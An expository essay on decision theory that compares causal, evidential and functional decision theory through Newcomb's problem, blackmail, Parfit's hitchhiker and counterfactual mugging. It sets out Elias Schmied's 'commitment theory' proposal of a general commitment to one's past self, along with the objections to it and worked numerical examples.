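# Commitment theory: carrying out updateless decisions through loyalty to one's past self

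## Background: choosing when someone has already predicted the choice

Decision theory studies how a person ought to choose among the acts open to them, given what they believe and want. Most of the philosophers, economists and computer scientists who work on it start from the rule of maximising expected utility. To apply the rule, a person scores each outcome an act might lead to by how much they want it, weights the scores by their probabilities, and takes the act with the highest total. For most choices, this leaves little to argue about. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to estimate the chance of rain and how much they mind getting wet, and their decision won't change the weather.

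The arguments begin when part of a person's situation depends on a forecast of what they will choose. A predictor makes this forecast and acts on it, usually before the person has chosen. Writers often call the predictor Omega and assume that Omega is almost never wrong. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the person to take only that box, and has left it empty if she expected them to take both. The predictor is gone by the time the person chooses.

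Nobody meets a predictor that good, but Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that cruder versions of the problem are common, because anyone who offers a contract, joins an alliance or makes a threat is guessing what the other party will do later.

### Three ways to compare acts

To maximise expected utility, a person has to imagine acts they will not perform. Philosophers disagree about what else should change in the imagined world when the act changes.

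Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act one expects to have the best effects. When causal decision theorists compare acts, they hold fixed everything the acts wouldn't affect. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box already holds either the million or nothing. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way, so a causal decision theorist takes both. A good predictor will usually have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, in which case the causal decision theorist gets only $1,000.

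Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Taking only the opaque box would be good news, since a reliable predictor would then very probably have filled it. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box and usually gets the million. Critics object that an act can be good news without having good effects. In the smoking lesion example, a defect in the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the usual account, an evidential decision theorist abstains because smoking would be bad news, even though abstaining doesn't reduce the risk of cancer. Some versions of EDT avoid this verdict, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves think the example is so confused that philosophers should stop using it.

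Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), under which one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. They compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum though neither affects the other. A predictor with an accurate model of how someone reasons likewise reaches the same answer as that person. A follower of FDT who imagines taking both boxes also imagines that the predictor foresaw it and left the opaque box empty, so she takes one box. In the smoking case she smokes, because the lesion doesn't model her reasoning and smoking is only correlated with cancer. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, compares the three theories by how much their followers change in the imagined world. An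 evidential decision theorist changes a great deal, a causal decision theorist as little as possible, and a follower of FDT something in between.

Part of FDT is unfinished. A decision procedure has only one output for a given input, so imagining a different one means imagining a mathematical falsehood, such as 6288 + 1048 not equaling 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from such a supposition, but they regard the gap as technical and point out that people manage this kind of reasoning tolerably well in practice.

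### The blackmailer and the driver

CDT and EDT give different answers to Newcomb's problem, but in some other problems followers of both theories make the same choice and do badly. Two of these problems matter most for what follows.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (Schmied, 2026) gives a simple version of the blackmail case. A person has received a threat from a near-perfect predictor, who says he will publish something embarrassing he knows about them unless they pay $100. Making the threat by itself leaves the predictor slightly worse off, and he would not have made it unless he expected them to pay.

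A person who weighs only the consequences still to come should pay the $100 if the embarrassment would be worse, since the prediction is already in the past. EDT also recommends paying, because once the threat has arrived, paying is better news than refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a harsher case, in which a blackmailer starts a computer program that will publish material ruinous to both parties unless the victim wires $1,000 within a day. She cannot stop the program once it is running, and she starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Causal and evidential decision theorists would both pay, and she knows this, so she targets them.

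The other case is named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert with no money on them. A driver stops, but he will take them to the city only if he expects them to go to a cash machine there and give him $1,000. He is very good at telling whether people mean what they say, and he cannot enforce payment after they arrive. The hitchhiker is now at the cash machine.

Here too, the consequences still to come favor keeping the money. The rescue has already happened, and doing so cannot undo it. A causal decision theorist sees nothing to gain by paying. An evidential decision theorist already knows they are safe in the city, so paying would tell them only that they were $1,000 poorer. Neither would pay, and because the driver can tell this in the desert, the driver will probably leave them there.

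The blackmail victim suffers for being willing to pay and the hitchhiker for being unwilling, so neither always paying nor always refusing works in both cases. Both could do better by settling their choice beforehand through precommitment, which is anything done in advance that makes a later choice certain or more likely. For example, a person can sign a contract or deposit money with a third party who will keep it if they back out. The strictest form, binding, leaves no later chance to deviate. If the victim had made it certain that they would refuse blackmail, the predictor would have had no reason to threaten them. If the hitchhiker could make it certain that they would pay, they would be rescued and pay $1,000.

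Nearly everyone agrees that it makes sense to precommit before the forecast is made. Schmied says that everyone agrees on this in the blackmail case, and Yudkowsky and Soares observe that causal and evidential decision theorists would both pay for the chance to commit in advance to refusing the blackmailer. The agreement is wide because it needs no unusual theory: a precommitment made before the forecast changes the forecast by ordinary cause and effect. A causal decision theorist can therefore approve of making the precommitment, though the same causal reasoning will later lead them to regret having to honour it.

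### Deciding before or after the facts are in

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation that might arise, such as "refuse if anyone blackmails me, and pay if a driver rescues me on that condition". Updateless choice means following the policy that looked best before one learned which situation one is in. At the cash machine, an updateless hitchhiker asks which policy would have looked best from the desert. That policy includes paying the driver, so they pay, even if they never made a promise or signed anything.

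An updateless chooser still responds to new information whenever the best policy includes a response to it. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, raised the worry that such a chooser would ignore what they had learned. Suppose someone used to think they preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and found that they preferred hummus. If they judge by their earlier beliefs, it seems they would have to order the avocado. Abram Demski, who works on this family of theories, replied under the post that they would not, because even by their earlier beliefs the policy "order whichever I turn out to like" beats "order avocado regardless". Updateless choosers usually end up making the same choice as if they had updated their beliefs and then chosen, but the results differ in cases like the hitchhiker's, where somebody has already acted on a forecast of the response.

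According to Greene's *Rationality and Success* (2013), orthodox decision theory requires people to privilege the perspective they have at the moment of decision. Whether they should do so is a separate question from whether to compare acts by their effects or by the evidence they provide, though arguments about predictors often conflate the two.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) most clearly separates the act from the rule that produces it. An ordinary causal graph has a point for each variable (here the act, the forecast and the payoff) and an arrow from each cause to its effect. A mechanised graph adds a point for whatever governs each variable. The agent's decision rule governs the act by specifying what they would do in response to each thing they might see. When there is only one choice to make, this rule is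 the same as their policy. The arrow to the forecast starts from the rule because a predictor forecasts how the person would respond. For example, a blackmailer can be right that someone would refuse without ever threatening them. Starting the arrow at the rule also avoids a paradox. If the forecast depended on the act itself, no predictor could be accurate about a person who saw the forecast and then did the opposite.

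On such a graph, we can imagine changing the act, which leaves the forecast as it was, or changing the rule, which changes both the act and the forecast. MacDermott and colleagues show that updateless choice requires both choosing a rule and no longer treating one's observations as given. For example, a hitchhiker who chooses the best rule given that they are already in the city will still keep the money.

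They therefore sort decision theories along two axes. The first is how a theory compares the options, which can be evidential, causal or functional. The second is whether it takes one's observations as given (updateful) or chooses a rule without doing so (updateless). This makes six theories, and MacDermott and colleagues worked out what a follower of each would do in three problems. The first is Newcomb's problem. The second is a version in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor has supplied the million only if she expected the person to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million. The third is the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents who reason identically must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

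| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT (updateful) | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT (updateful) | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT (updateless) | one box | one box | cooperate |

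With transparent boxes, the choice depends only on whether the person updates. Updateful choosers take both boxes, and updateless ones leave the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares regard leaving it as exactly equivalent to paying the driver, so the same column shows who pays at the cash machine, including an updateless causal decision theorist. In the twin problem there is nothing to observe before choosing, so updatelessness makes no difference, and a causal decision theorist defects either way.

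Deciding early still leaves open whether to compare policies by their effects or by the news they bring. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which no commitment the agent makes after birth causally influences the predictor. Someone who ranks policies by their effects will then still plan to take both boxes, while someone who ranks them by news value will plan to take one. The updateless causal decision theorist in the table takes one box because the graph has an arrow from their rule to the forecast, and would take both without that arrow.

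Schmied leaves decision theory to settle whether to judge an act by its effects or by the news it gives. He treats updating as a separate question, which he calls commitment theory. The name comes from the "great commitment" he proposes people make, which is to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to.

### Whether a good policy makes the act rational

Even if precommitting would have been wise, it does not follow that a person who never precommitted should act as if they had. In a later post, Schwarz explains how the first idea can lead to the second. People might bind themselves to take one box in case they ever meet Newcomb's problem. They might go further and turn themselves into agents who, in every situation, blindly make whatever choice is made by those who do well in it. It is a small further step to say that a rational agent makes these choices deliberately, because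 those who do well make them. The resulting family of theories includes FDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to predictably behave as though one had. Precommitting takes foresight and sometimes money, and a person may meet the driver before thinking to do it. Followers of FDT need no preparation, because they "simply act as they would have ideally precommitted to act". They pay the driver at the cash machine. They refuse to pay the blackmailer even after receiving her letter and knowing that she has misjudged them, though they would pay if such misjudgements were common enough.

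Yudkowsky and Soares give two further arguments for FDT. Economists usually hold that a rational person should never expect to be worse off for learning something, yet an evidential decision theorist facing transparent boxes would pay not to see inside them. They also think a sound theory of choice should endorse its own use, whereas causal decision theorists who expect to face predictors have reason to abandon their theory. They admit that their case depends mainly on the fact that people who choose by FDT get more of what they want.

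The traditional reply is that some situations reward irrational people. Schwarz defends it in *On Functional Decision Theory* with the example of someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, so even a person disposed to refuse might be threatened. The victim is certain that nothing like this will happen again, so refusing sends no signal to anyone. Schwarz thinks the victim should clearly pay. He considers it irrelevant that a refuser would probably have avoided the threat, because the victim can no longer avoid it. He calls the advice to refuse insane, but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

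Schwarz also doubts that followers of FDT do better. Whether they do depends on which people are compared. Those who pay do best among people who have already received a blackmail letter, but those known to refuse do best among everyone a blackmailer might consider, because they seldom get a letter. Schwarz accepts that the wider comparison can make sense, but he notes that its result depends on the environment, and that it would be foolish to become a follower of FDT in a world where someone set out to punish them. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it unfair to penalise people for how they decide, as such examples do, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people will do. They concede that they cannot yet define a fair problem precisely.

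Schwarz also gives a case with no predictor. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing even in misery. So by FDT he should have the child, and he ends up with a much worse life than a causal decision theorist would. To help people resist blackmail, Schwarz would rather change what they care about than have them adopt FDT. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse a blackmailer even if they follow CDT, and blackmailers will learn to leave such people alone.

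The disagreement has changed little since. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT, arguing that once one accepts that the agent and predictor depend on the same decision procedure, taking one box must be correct. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) criticizes FDT and reports that nearly all analytic philosophers who like the rationalist community, the online circle where FDT has most of its following, still complain about the community's errors in decision theory.

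MacAskill's objection starts from a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: a person who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the one that brings the most. Anyone who pays the driver after reaching the city violates this principle. So does the follower of FDT in MacAskill's best-known example, who takes a box despite seeing a live bomb in it. He also thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares have missed the difference between a standard for right acts and a standard for good decision procedures. In chess, checkmate decides who has won, but a player who wants to win follows rules of thumb about openings and the value of pieces. CDT and EDT are proposals about which acts are right. MacAskill reads FDT as mostly a proposal about which procedure gives the best results, and that procedure may well produce some wrong acts.

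His alternative is to judge characters, dispositions and rules by their effects, as well as acts. It can then be right to be someone who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, even though defecting is the right act. MacAskill says that much the same holds for blackmail and for Parfit's hitchhiker. Cooperating is still irrational, but it comes from a disposition that it is rational to have. This explains why nearly everyone favours precommitment, without implying that it is rational to pay once the hitchhiker reaches the cash machine. The hitchhiker still has a practical difficulty, because the driver will take them only if he can see that they will pay, even if they are convinced that paying will be irrational when the time comes.

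## The proposal: one general commitment to one's past self

Elias Schmied's 2026 essay, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, describes how a hitchhiker who accepts MacAskill's view can become someone who pays, without changing their mind about what is rational. The hitchhiker forms a lasting attachment to doing what their past self would have committed to, and at the cash machine this attachment makes them pay.

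Schmied says that very little of the theory is his own. He wants to present it so that people who find FDT absurd can accept its advice. He starts from a suspicion, voiced on both sides, that the two camps are working on different questions. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks that much of the disagreement is about what decision theory is for and what words like "right" mean. MacAskill has written that FDT "is not playing the same game as CDT or EDT". Schmied therefore supposes, for the sake of argument, that the followers of FDT were never doing decision theory, and he gives their subject a separate name.

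### The argument

Schmied writes informally, and at one point he counts to three so that he and the reader can make the commitment together. As numbered premises, his argument runs:

1. In some situations it is good to have precommitted to a choice.
2. Nobody can foresee each of these situations and precommit for it separately.
3. So it is good to commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to.
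4. People can make such a commitment by an inner change, without contracts or deposits.
5. Someone who has made it will choose as FDT recommends.

The blackmail case supports the first premise, which hardly anyone disputes. The second premise is about which situations a commitment covers. A vow never to give in to blackmail doesn't cover the case of the driver in the desert, and a cruder vow, such as "never hand over money because somebody predicted that I would", would lead the driver to leave the person there. Schmied makes a similar complaint about MacAskill's proposal to judge dispositions and rules by their effects. People form their dispositions with certain situations in mind and then meet one that they could not have taken into account. He calls dispositions and rules "leaky human approximations" of the ideal of working out afresh in each situation which precommitment would have been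 best.

The great commitment is a promise to oneself to live up to that ideal. The person adopts a standard and finds out what it requires only when a situation arises. Commitment theory, as a field of research, is the study of which situations the great commitment covers and to what extent. Schmied includes earlier technical work in this field, such as Wei Dai's 2010 work on how to implement updateless choice.

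The inner change in the fourth premise is supposed to be familiar, like telling oneself in the evening to get up early. For the fifth premise, Schmied relies on how advocates of updateless choice describe it. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant wrote in 2019 that under updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, an agent should do "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do". Anyone who keeps the great commitment does this, at least where nobody forecast their choices before they committed.

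They still need a way to compare the commitments they might have made. If they compare them only by their effects, they will choose differently from FDT in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Schmied accepts this and thinks the great commitment works well with EDT. The fifth premise also assumes that FDT gives definite advice. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) denies this, arguing that nobody can make sense of the false mathematical suppositions that FDT requires.

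### Dividing the work with decision theory

If the premises hold, a causal decision theorist and a follower of FDT can agree on what the hitchhiker should do before going into the desert and what the hitchhiker will then do in the city. They still disagree about whether to call the action in the city rational. Schmied responds by dividing the subject between decision theorists, who work out which choices are rational, and commitment theorists, who work out "how, precisely, we should force our future selves to be irrational".

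A commitment theorist agrees with the causal decision theorist that it is rational to pay the blackmailer. They still tell the victim to refuse, because it would have been good for the victim to have committed to refusing beforehand. In the umbrella case, nobody has acted on a prediction of the person's choice, so the person could have gained nothing by committing in advance, and a commitment theorist has nothing to add to the causal decision theorist's verdict.

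Schmied suggests, crediting the idea to Richard Ngo, that the second kind of work is central to being an agent, though it may seem odd to count it as part of the study of good decisions. A person can make plans only if they can expect their later self to cooperate. He describes decision theory as the study of how to get what one prefers, and commitment theory as the study of when to deliberately ignore one's preferences. Wei Dai objected in the comments to giving up the word "rational" so easily, and Schmied replied that he could just as well say rationality has two facets and people had noticed only one.

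### At the cash machine

In Schmied's version of the hitchhiker problem, the driver is Omega, and the hitchhiker made the great commitment some time before going into the desert. At the cash machine, the hitchhiker at first wants to save the $1,000, but then asks what they would have precommitted to. They would have precommitted to paying, so the great commitment requires them to pay.

After working this out, the hitchhiker still wishes they could just leave and still thinks paying is "obviously irrational". But leaving doesn't feel right, and they can't imagine doing it. They attribute this to the kind of person they have been since making the great commitment. Then it occurs to them that Omega rescued them for the same reason.

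Having been rescued gives the hitchhiker no reason to pay now, but it shows that making the commitment was a good decision. To keep it, they rely on their attachment to their past self, which must be strong enough to make them pay even though they believe that paying is irrational. A hitchhiker who follows FDT has no such conflict, because they believe that paying is rational.

Schmied's hitchhiker also has a real event in their past to be loyal to, because they once adopted a general standard that requires paying. They never promised Omega anything and may never have thought about drivers who can read people's intentions. Schmied assumes that the same person would have kept the money before making the great commitment.

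### Acting correctly

Schmied says the hitchhiker "acts correctly" when they pay. A person acts correctly when they do what their past self would have committed to, out of loyalty to that past self. He also describes this as cooperating and being coherent with one's past self. He presents it as a new consideration, separate from which act is rational.

The hitchhiker says that the pull they feel is not moral. The desert case is a poor test of this, because most people would think the hitchhiker owes the driver the money. Blackmail is a better test, because the victim owes the blackmailer nothing, and if the secret would embarrass only the victim, paying $100 to keep it quiet doesn't obviously wrong anyone. Refusing is still correct, because the victim would have committed to it.

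The great commitment also differs from concern for reputation. Someone might refuse one blackmailer to discourage others, but that is an ordinary causal reason, and it disappears if nobody will ever hear of the refusal. Schmied sets Bomb*, his hardest case, at the end of the universe, where the person choosing will never meet anyone again or face another predicted choice. He thinks the great commitment applies there too.

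Fear of punishment is harder to separate from acting correctly. A contract or a deposit works by penalizing people who back out, and Omega can't penalize the hitchhiker for not paying. But people can also punish themselves. The person in Bomb* says that if they betrayed their past self, "I would hate myself". If the hitchhiker pays to avoid hating themselves, then self-hatred is one of the effects of keeping the money, and a causal decision theorist who minded it enough would call paying rational. Refusing can be rational in the same way for the blackmail victim who is too proud to submit. For paying to be irrational, as Schmied says it is, the hitchhiker must prefer to keep the money even after counting the self-hatred. His account therefore has to rest mainly on the hitchhiker's other report, that they can't imagine leaving.

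The idea that people might simply decide to be loyal in this way is older than the essay. In *Anthropic decision theory*, Armstrong (2011) studied choices by people who don't know which of several copies of themselves they are, or which day it is. In his main example, Sleeping Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and the experimenters toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a potion that makes her forget Monday, and wake her again on Tuesday. Each time she wakes, they offer her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

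Suppose she wants money only for a cause outside herself, and the coupon costs £*x*. If she buys it every time she wakes, the cause loses £*x* if the coin lands heads and gains £2(1 − *x*) if it lands tails, because she then buys twice. The loss and the gain are equal when *x* is 2/3, so on Sunday she wants her later selves to buy the coupon at any price below about 67 pence.

Armstrong concludes that they will buy it, because he assumes what he calls temporal consistency. This means that a person with the same knowledge and preferences at two times would never give up anything of value at the earlier time to change their later decision. In the 2017 revision of the paper, he remarks that an agent could simply decide to become a consistent person. Schmied asks for much the same decision, but his version is more demanding. Armstrong's assumption applies when the two selves know the same things,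 whereas the great commitment requires the hitchhiker at the cash machine to pay even though they know that the rescue has already happened. Armstrong also uses consistency to find the correct decision, while Schmied leaves the decision theorist's verdict unchanged and adds loyalty on top of it.

### Is the commitment good by definition?

Schmied calls the great commitment tautologically good, reasoning that it must be good to precommit to the actions that it would have been good to have precommitted to. This is close to a tautology when applied to one situation at a time. For example, if it would be good to have committed to refusing blackmail, then it is good to commit to refusing blackmail. But the great commitment is a single lasting fact about a person, and others can respond to that fact as well as to what the person would do in any particular situation.

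A commenter on the essay objected that one can always imagine a situation that punishes people for exactly this commitment. For example, a billionaire with a brain scanner might fine people $10,000 if they have ever made the great commitment, whatever they go on to do. Even if the commitment picks out the best thing to have committed to in every other situation they meet, they would have been $10,000 better off without it.

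Schmied could reply that the great commitment already includes exceptions. If somebody rewarded only people who give in to blackmail, it would have been good to have committed to giving in, so a person who kept the great commitment would give in and collect the reward. This reply works whenever others respond to what the person would do, but it fails against the billionaire, who fines people for having made the commitment even if they drop it later. Yudkowsky and Soares would call this an unfair penalty on how people decide. But even an unfair exception shows that the third premise isn't a tautology.

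The premise can still be defended as a claim about odds. The commitment is worth making if a person expects to gain more from it in some situations than they lose in others, after allowing for the effort of making and keeping it. Suppose someone expects to gain $500 over their lifetime from being a person who keeps such commitments, and thinks they have a one-in-a-million chance of meeting the billionaire. The expected fine is one cent, which hardly affects the decision.

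Whether the odds are this good depends on which problems people face. A commenter on Schwarz's blog claimed in April 2023 that people face problems like Newcomb's all the time, since it resembles the prisoner's dilemma and other problems of cooperation, and that they face "revenge-style games" much less often. This seems right, since lenders and employers try to forecast whether people will keep their word, and hardly anyone fines people for their theory of choice. But the commenter gave no count of such situations. People who already keep their promises and look after their reputation also get many of the same gains, so only the additional gains should count in favor of the great commitment.

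There is also some risk of committing to the wrong thing. After Schmied's count of three, one reader asked whether they had just precommitted to always demanding $9 in a $10 ultimatum game. In this game, one person proposes how to split the money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. A commitment to demanding $9 is profitable against someone who gives way, but it leaves both people with nothing if the other has committed to refusing such offers. Another reader reported that one part of their brain had started trying to make the commitment while another part was screaming that doing so without thinking it through would be extremely stupid.

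Schmied answered a similar worry by saying that he had left the commitment vague on purpose. If it turns out to require something crazy, a person can decide that they never meant anything like that. This makes the commitment safer to adopt but could also make it useless. A hitchhiker might decide at the cash machine that they had never meant to include payments of $1,000, and a driver who foresaw this would leave them in the desert. A person can revise their view of what it would have been good to commit to and still get the benefits, as long as they don't treat their reluctance to pay as a reason for revising it.

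The commenter who raised the punishment objection also thought Schmied's claim was so modest that it was fairly trivial. Ordinary decision theorists already agree that if people first settle on a procedure and then follow it, they should settle on the one that gives the best results. The commenter was interested in the stronger claim that rationality somehow requires people to think about their choices in this way, which Schmied does not make.

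The proposal may well be trivial as a contribution to decision theory. Schmied expects many readers to find the core claim obvious, and the proposal is meant to be acceptable to a causal decision theorist. But a causal decision theorist who agrees that it would be good to be a reliable payer still has to become one. It is not trivial that a person can do this by an inner change, or that the change will last until they reach the cash machine and believe it would be rational to walk away. Schmied calls it an empirical question whether anyone could keep the commitment if it meant their death. Whether people could keep it at lower stakes is also an empirical question, and the proposal's usefulness depends on the answer much more than on whether the third premise is a tautology.

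### A bridge between two camps

Schmied says in a footnote that commitment theory isn't the framing he prefers, and that it ultimately fails because nobody can avoid metaphysics. He offers it as common ground between academic decision theorists and followers of FDT. He subtitled the essay "An attempt at bridging a deep divide" on his newsletter, and he ends it with separate advice for each camp. He tells academic decision theorists that they can take something useful from FDT without having to call its strangest recommendations rational, and invites them to consider making the great commitment. He suggests that followers of FDT argue for commitment theory instead, because it is easier to persuade people that they have overlooked something new than that they have been wrong about something familiar.

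Anyone who claims that the strange choices are themselves rational has to explain how a choice made now can bear on a forecast made long ago. Schmied thinks that any serious attempt to justify this leads to metaphysical questions about changing the past or whether alternate realities exist. A commitment theorist can avoid these questions because the commitment came before the forecast and influenced it in the ordinary way. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, his introduction to the series of posts that begins with the essay, Schmied calls commitment theory "very mundane and uncontroversial" and says that discussion should start there. Later in the series, he argues that the metaphysics needed for the full view is true.

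In the comments, Schmied told Wei Dai that he wouldn't want people who already favour FDT to adopt commitment theory as their actual model. He meant it for one-on-one conversations, where it often helps to discuss smaller claims before the deepest disagreements. He said that if everybody accepted it, they would stop arguing about Newcomb's problem and start discussing metaphysics. Wei Dai worried that such a compromise would win more agreement in the short run but cause more confusion about the real concept later, and asked how these conversations had gone. Schmied had not had any, because few people where he lives want to talk about decision theory.

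## Working out what the past self would have committed to

At the cash machine, Schmied's hitchhiker sees almost at once what they would have precommitted to. Other cases take some arithmetic, and the answer can depend on which moment in the past the person reasons from. Schmied gives no formula, but his examples follow roughly these steps:

1. Fix a vantage point, which is an earlier time together with the information the person held then.
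2. List the policies the person could have committed to.
3. Work out how the predictor would have responded to each policy.
4. Weigh the outcomes of each policy by the probabilities the person held at the vantage point, and add them up.
5. Follow the policy with the highest total now, even if another act has come to look better.

A causal decision theorist planning ahead of the forecast would go through the first four steps too. Only the fifth needs the great commitment.

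### Three worked examples

Suppose the predictor in the blackmail case forecasts correctly 99% of the time, whatever the victim's policy. He demands $100, he always carries out his threat if the victim refuses, and the leak would cost the victim $5,000. The vantage point is some time before he makes his forecast. He threatens someone committed to refusing only when he wrongly expects them to pay, and he threatens someone committed to paying whenever he forecasts correctly.

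- Refuse: 1% × $5,000 = $50 lost on average
- Pay: 99% × $100 = $99 lost on average

The past self would therefore have committed to refusing. Refusing costs, on average, 1% of the damage from the leak, so it is the better policy only if the leak would cost less than $9,900. This is the $100 demand multiplied by the 99-to-1 odds that the forecast is right. If the predictor were merely guessing, the odds would be even, and refusing would be better only if the leak would cost less than $100, which is the same threshold that someone who had never heard of predictors would use.

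Schwarz's victim can escape ruin by paying $1, and Schwarz thinks the victim should pay. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, the rule implies that the victim's past self would have committed to refusing only if the blackmailer makes fewer than about one mistake in a million forecasts. A commitment theorist would pay a less reliable blackmailer, and so would disagree with Schwarz only when the blackmailer is that accurate.

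In Parfit's hitchhiker, suppose the driver is also right 99% of the time, the fee is $1,000, and the hitchhiker values their life at $1 million.

- Pay: 99% × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010
- Keep the money: 1% × $1,000,000 = $10,000

The exact numbers hardly matter here. Paying would still be the better policy if the driver were right only 51% of the time. If the driver is right 99% of the time, the past self would have agreed to pay up to about $989,900.

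The third case is harder to accept. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines that Omega, whom the person knows to be honest, announces that he has tossed a fair coin and it came up tails. He asks for $100. If the coin had come up heads, he would have given the person $10,000, but only if he had forecast that they would pay on tails. Nothing else will ever come of the choice. Before the toss, the sums would have been:

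- Pay on tails: 50% × $10,000 − 50% × $100 = $4,950 gained on average
- Refuse: $0

These figures assume that Omega never makes a mistake. If he is right 99% of the time, paying is worth $4,900 and refusing $50. Either way, the past self would have committed to paying, so the person now has to hand over $100 and gets nothing in return.

Commenters on the post disagreed about whether to pay. One asked readers to imagine Omega telling them instead that they had just missed out on $10,000 because he had foreseen that they would refuse to pay. They would then wish they were the sort of person who pays, and before the toss that outcome was just as likely. Another replied that the coin has already landed, so paying can't make the $10,000 any more likely.

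In some problems, updateless choice makes the person better off in the situation they are actually in. The hitchhiker who pays, for example, survives. In counterfactual mugging, the gain goes to other possible selves, whom the person deciding no longer believes exist. Demski (2018) makes a distinction along these lines in *Two Types of Updatelessness*, and adds that the size of the gain in counterfactual mugging depends entirely on the person's prior, meaning the probabilities they held before seeing the evidence.

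Blackmail by a fallible predictor is similar in some ways. A victim who refuses after a mistaken threat does lose $5,000, but the policy of refusing benefits the victim in the 99 cases out of 100 in which no threat would have come.

### What the past self may know

The argument for paying works only if the past self did not know how the coin would land. If we instead consult the self from after Omega announced the result, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so that self has no reason to commit to paying. The same is true of a self who knew before the toss that the coin had tails on both sides.

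The past self would have committed to paying even if the coin could not have landed heads, as long as they didn't know this. In a postscript, Nesov supposes that the coin is deterministic and lands tails in practically every version of events. A past self unaware of this would still have given heads a 50% chance and valued the commitment at $4,950. They would have committed to paying as long as they gave heads more than a 1 in 101 chance.

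Schmied thinks the case of the deterministic coin supports commitment theory. He argues that MacAskill's way of judging dispositions fails in this case, because a person who has learned that the coin had to land tails sees no possible benefit in being disposed to pay.

A commenter on the essay suggested placing the precommitment at any time before the person first learned that they would face the problem. Their example was a known puzzle in which a predictor knows whether a house has termites. The predictor sends the owner a letter demanding $1,000 only if the house is sound and the owner will pay, or the house is infested and the owner will refuse. The precommitment has to come before the letter, but it can come after the termites have moved in, because the owner doesn't yet know about them. At that point, a policy of paying would cost $1,000 whenever the house is sound and have no effect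 on whether it is infested, so the owner's past self would have committed to refusing.

Ignorance is harder to define when Omega uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin flip. Omega might use a distant digit of pi, and a person who has never worked it out can reasonably give each result a 50% chance. But one commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* imagined an Omega who would have paid out if the second prime number had been 4. Most people have known since school that it is 3, so they would have to pretend not to know this to find a reason to pay.

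In many cases, it is unclear how much the past self should know. If the bet depends on whether a very large number is prime, a few quick tests will shift the probabilities without settling the question. Demski asks how many of these tests the past self may run, and sees no natural place to stop. To commit to paying, the past self must know enough to understand the bet but not so much that it has no reason to pay.

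A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) proposed a simpler rule, under which people use everything they have calculated and set aside only what they have observed. Someone who followed it would pay if the outcome depended on an ordinary coin, but not if it depended on a digit of pi they had worked out. Soto replied that there is no sharp line between calculating and observing, and that others might still gain by breaking the rule. The rule is attractive because people would rarely have to pretend not to know arithmetic. But adopting it would mean giving up part of the advantage that Schmied claims over MacAskill, since a mathematical coin is the clearest example of one that could not have landed otherwise.

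### A past self who never existed

The suggestion to reason from just before the person learned of the problem is hard to apply to counterfactual mugging. In Nesov's version, the person first hears of the game when Omega announces that the coin has landed tails. They never knew the terms without also knowing the result, so the past self who valued the commitment at $4,950 never existed.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) points out that people who apply updateless theories usually invent this past self without noticing. They read that Omega has appeared and that the coin came up tails, then keep the first fact, discard the second, and set the chance of heads back to 50%. Demski thinks this step from a problem description to earlier probabilities deserves much more study than it gets.

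A real past self who had never heard of Omega would have had to consider other strange beings too. A commenter under Nesov's post described No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. No-mega asks for nothing and offers no choice. Suppose the past self expects to meet exactly one of the two, and gives No-mega a probability of *p*. Committing to pay is then worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950, and committing to refuse is worth *p* × $10,000. Refusing is the better policy if *p* is above about 33%.

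Some readers thought the example was a cheat because, once Omega has appeared, the chance of meeting No-mega instead hardly matters. Another reader objected that an updateless chooser isn't supposed to use the fact that Omega has appeared. Anyone who uses Omega's arrival to rule out No-mega, but doesn't use the announcement of tails to rule out heads, needs a reason for treating the two pieces of evidence differently.

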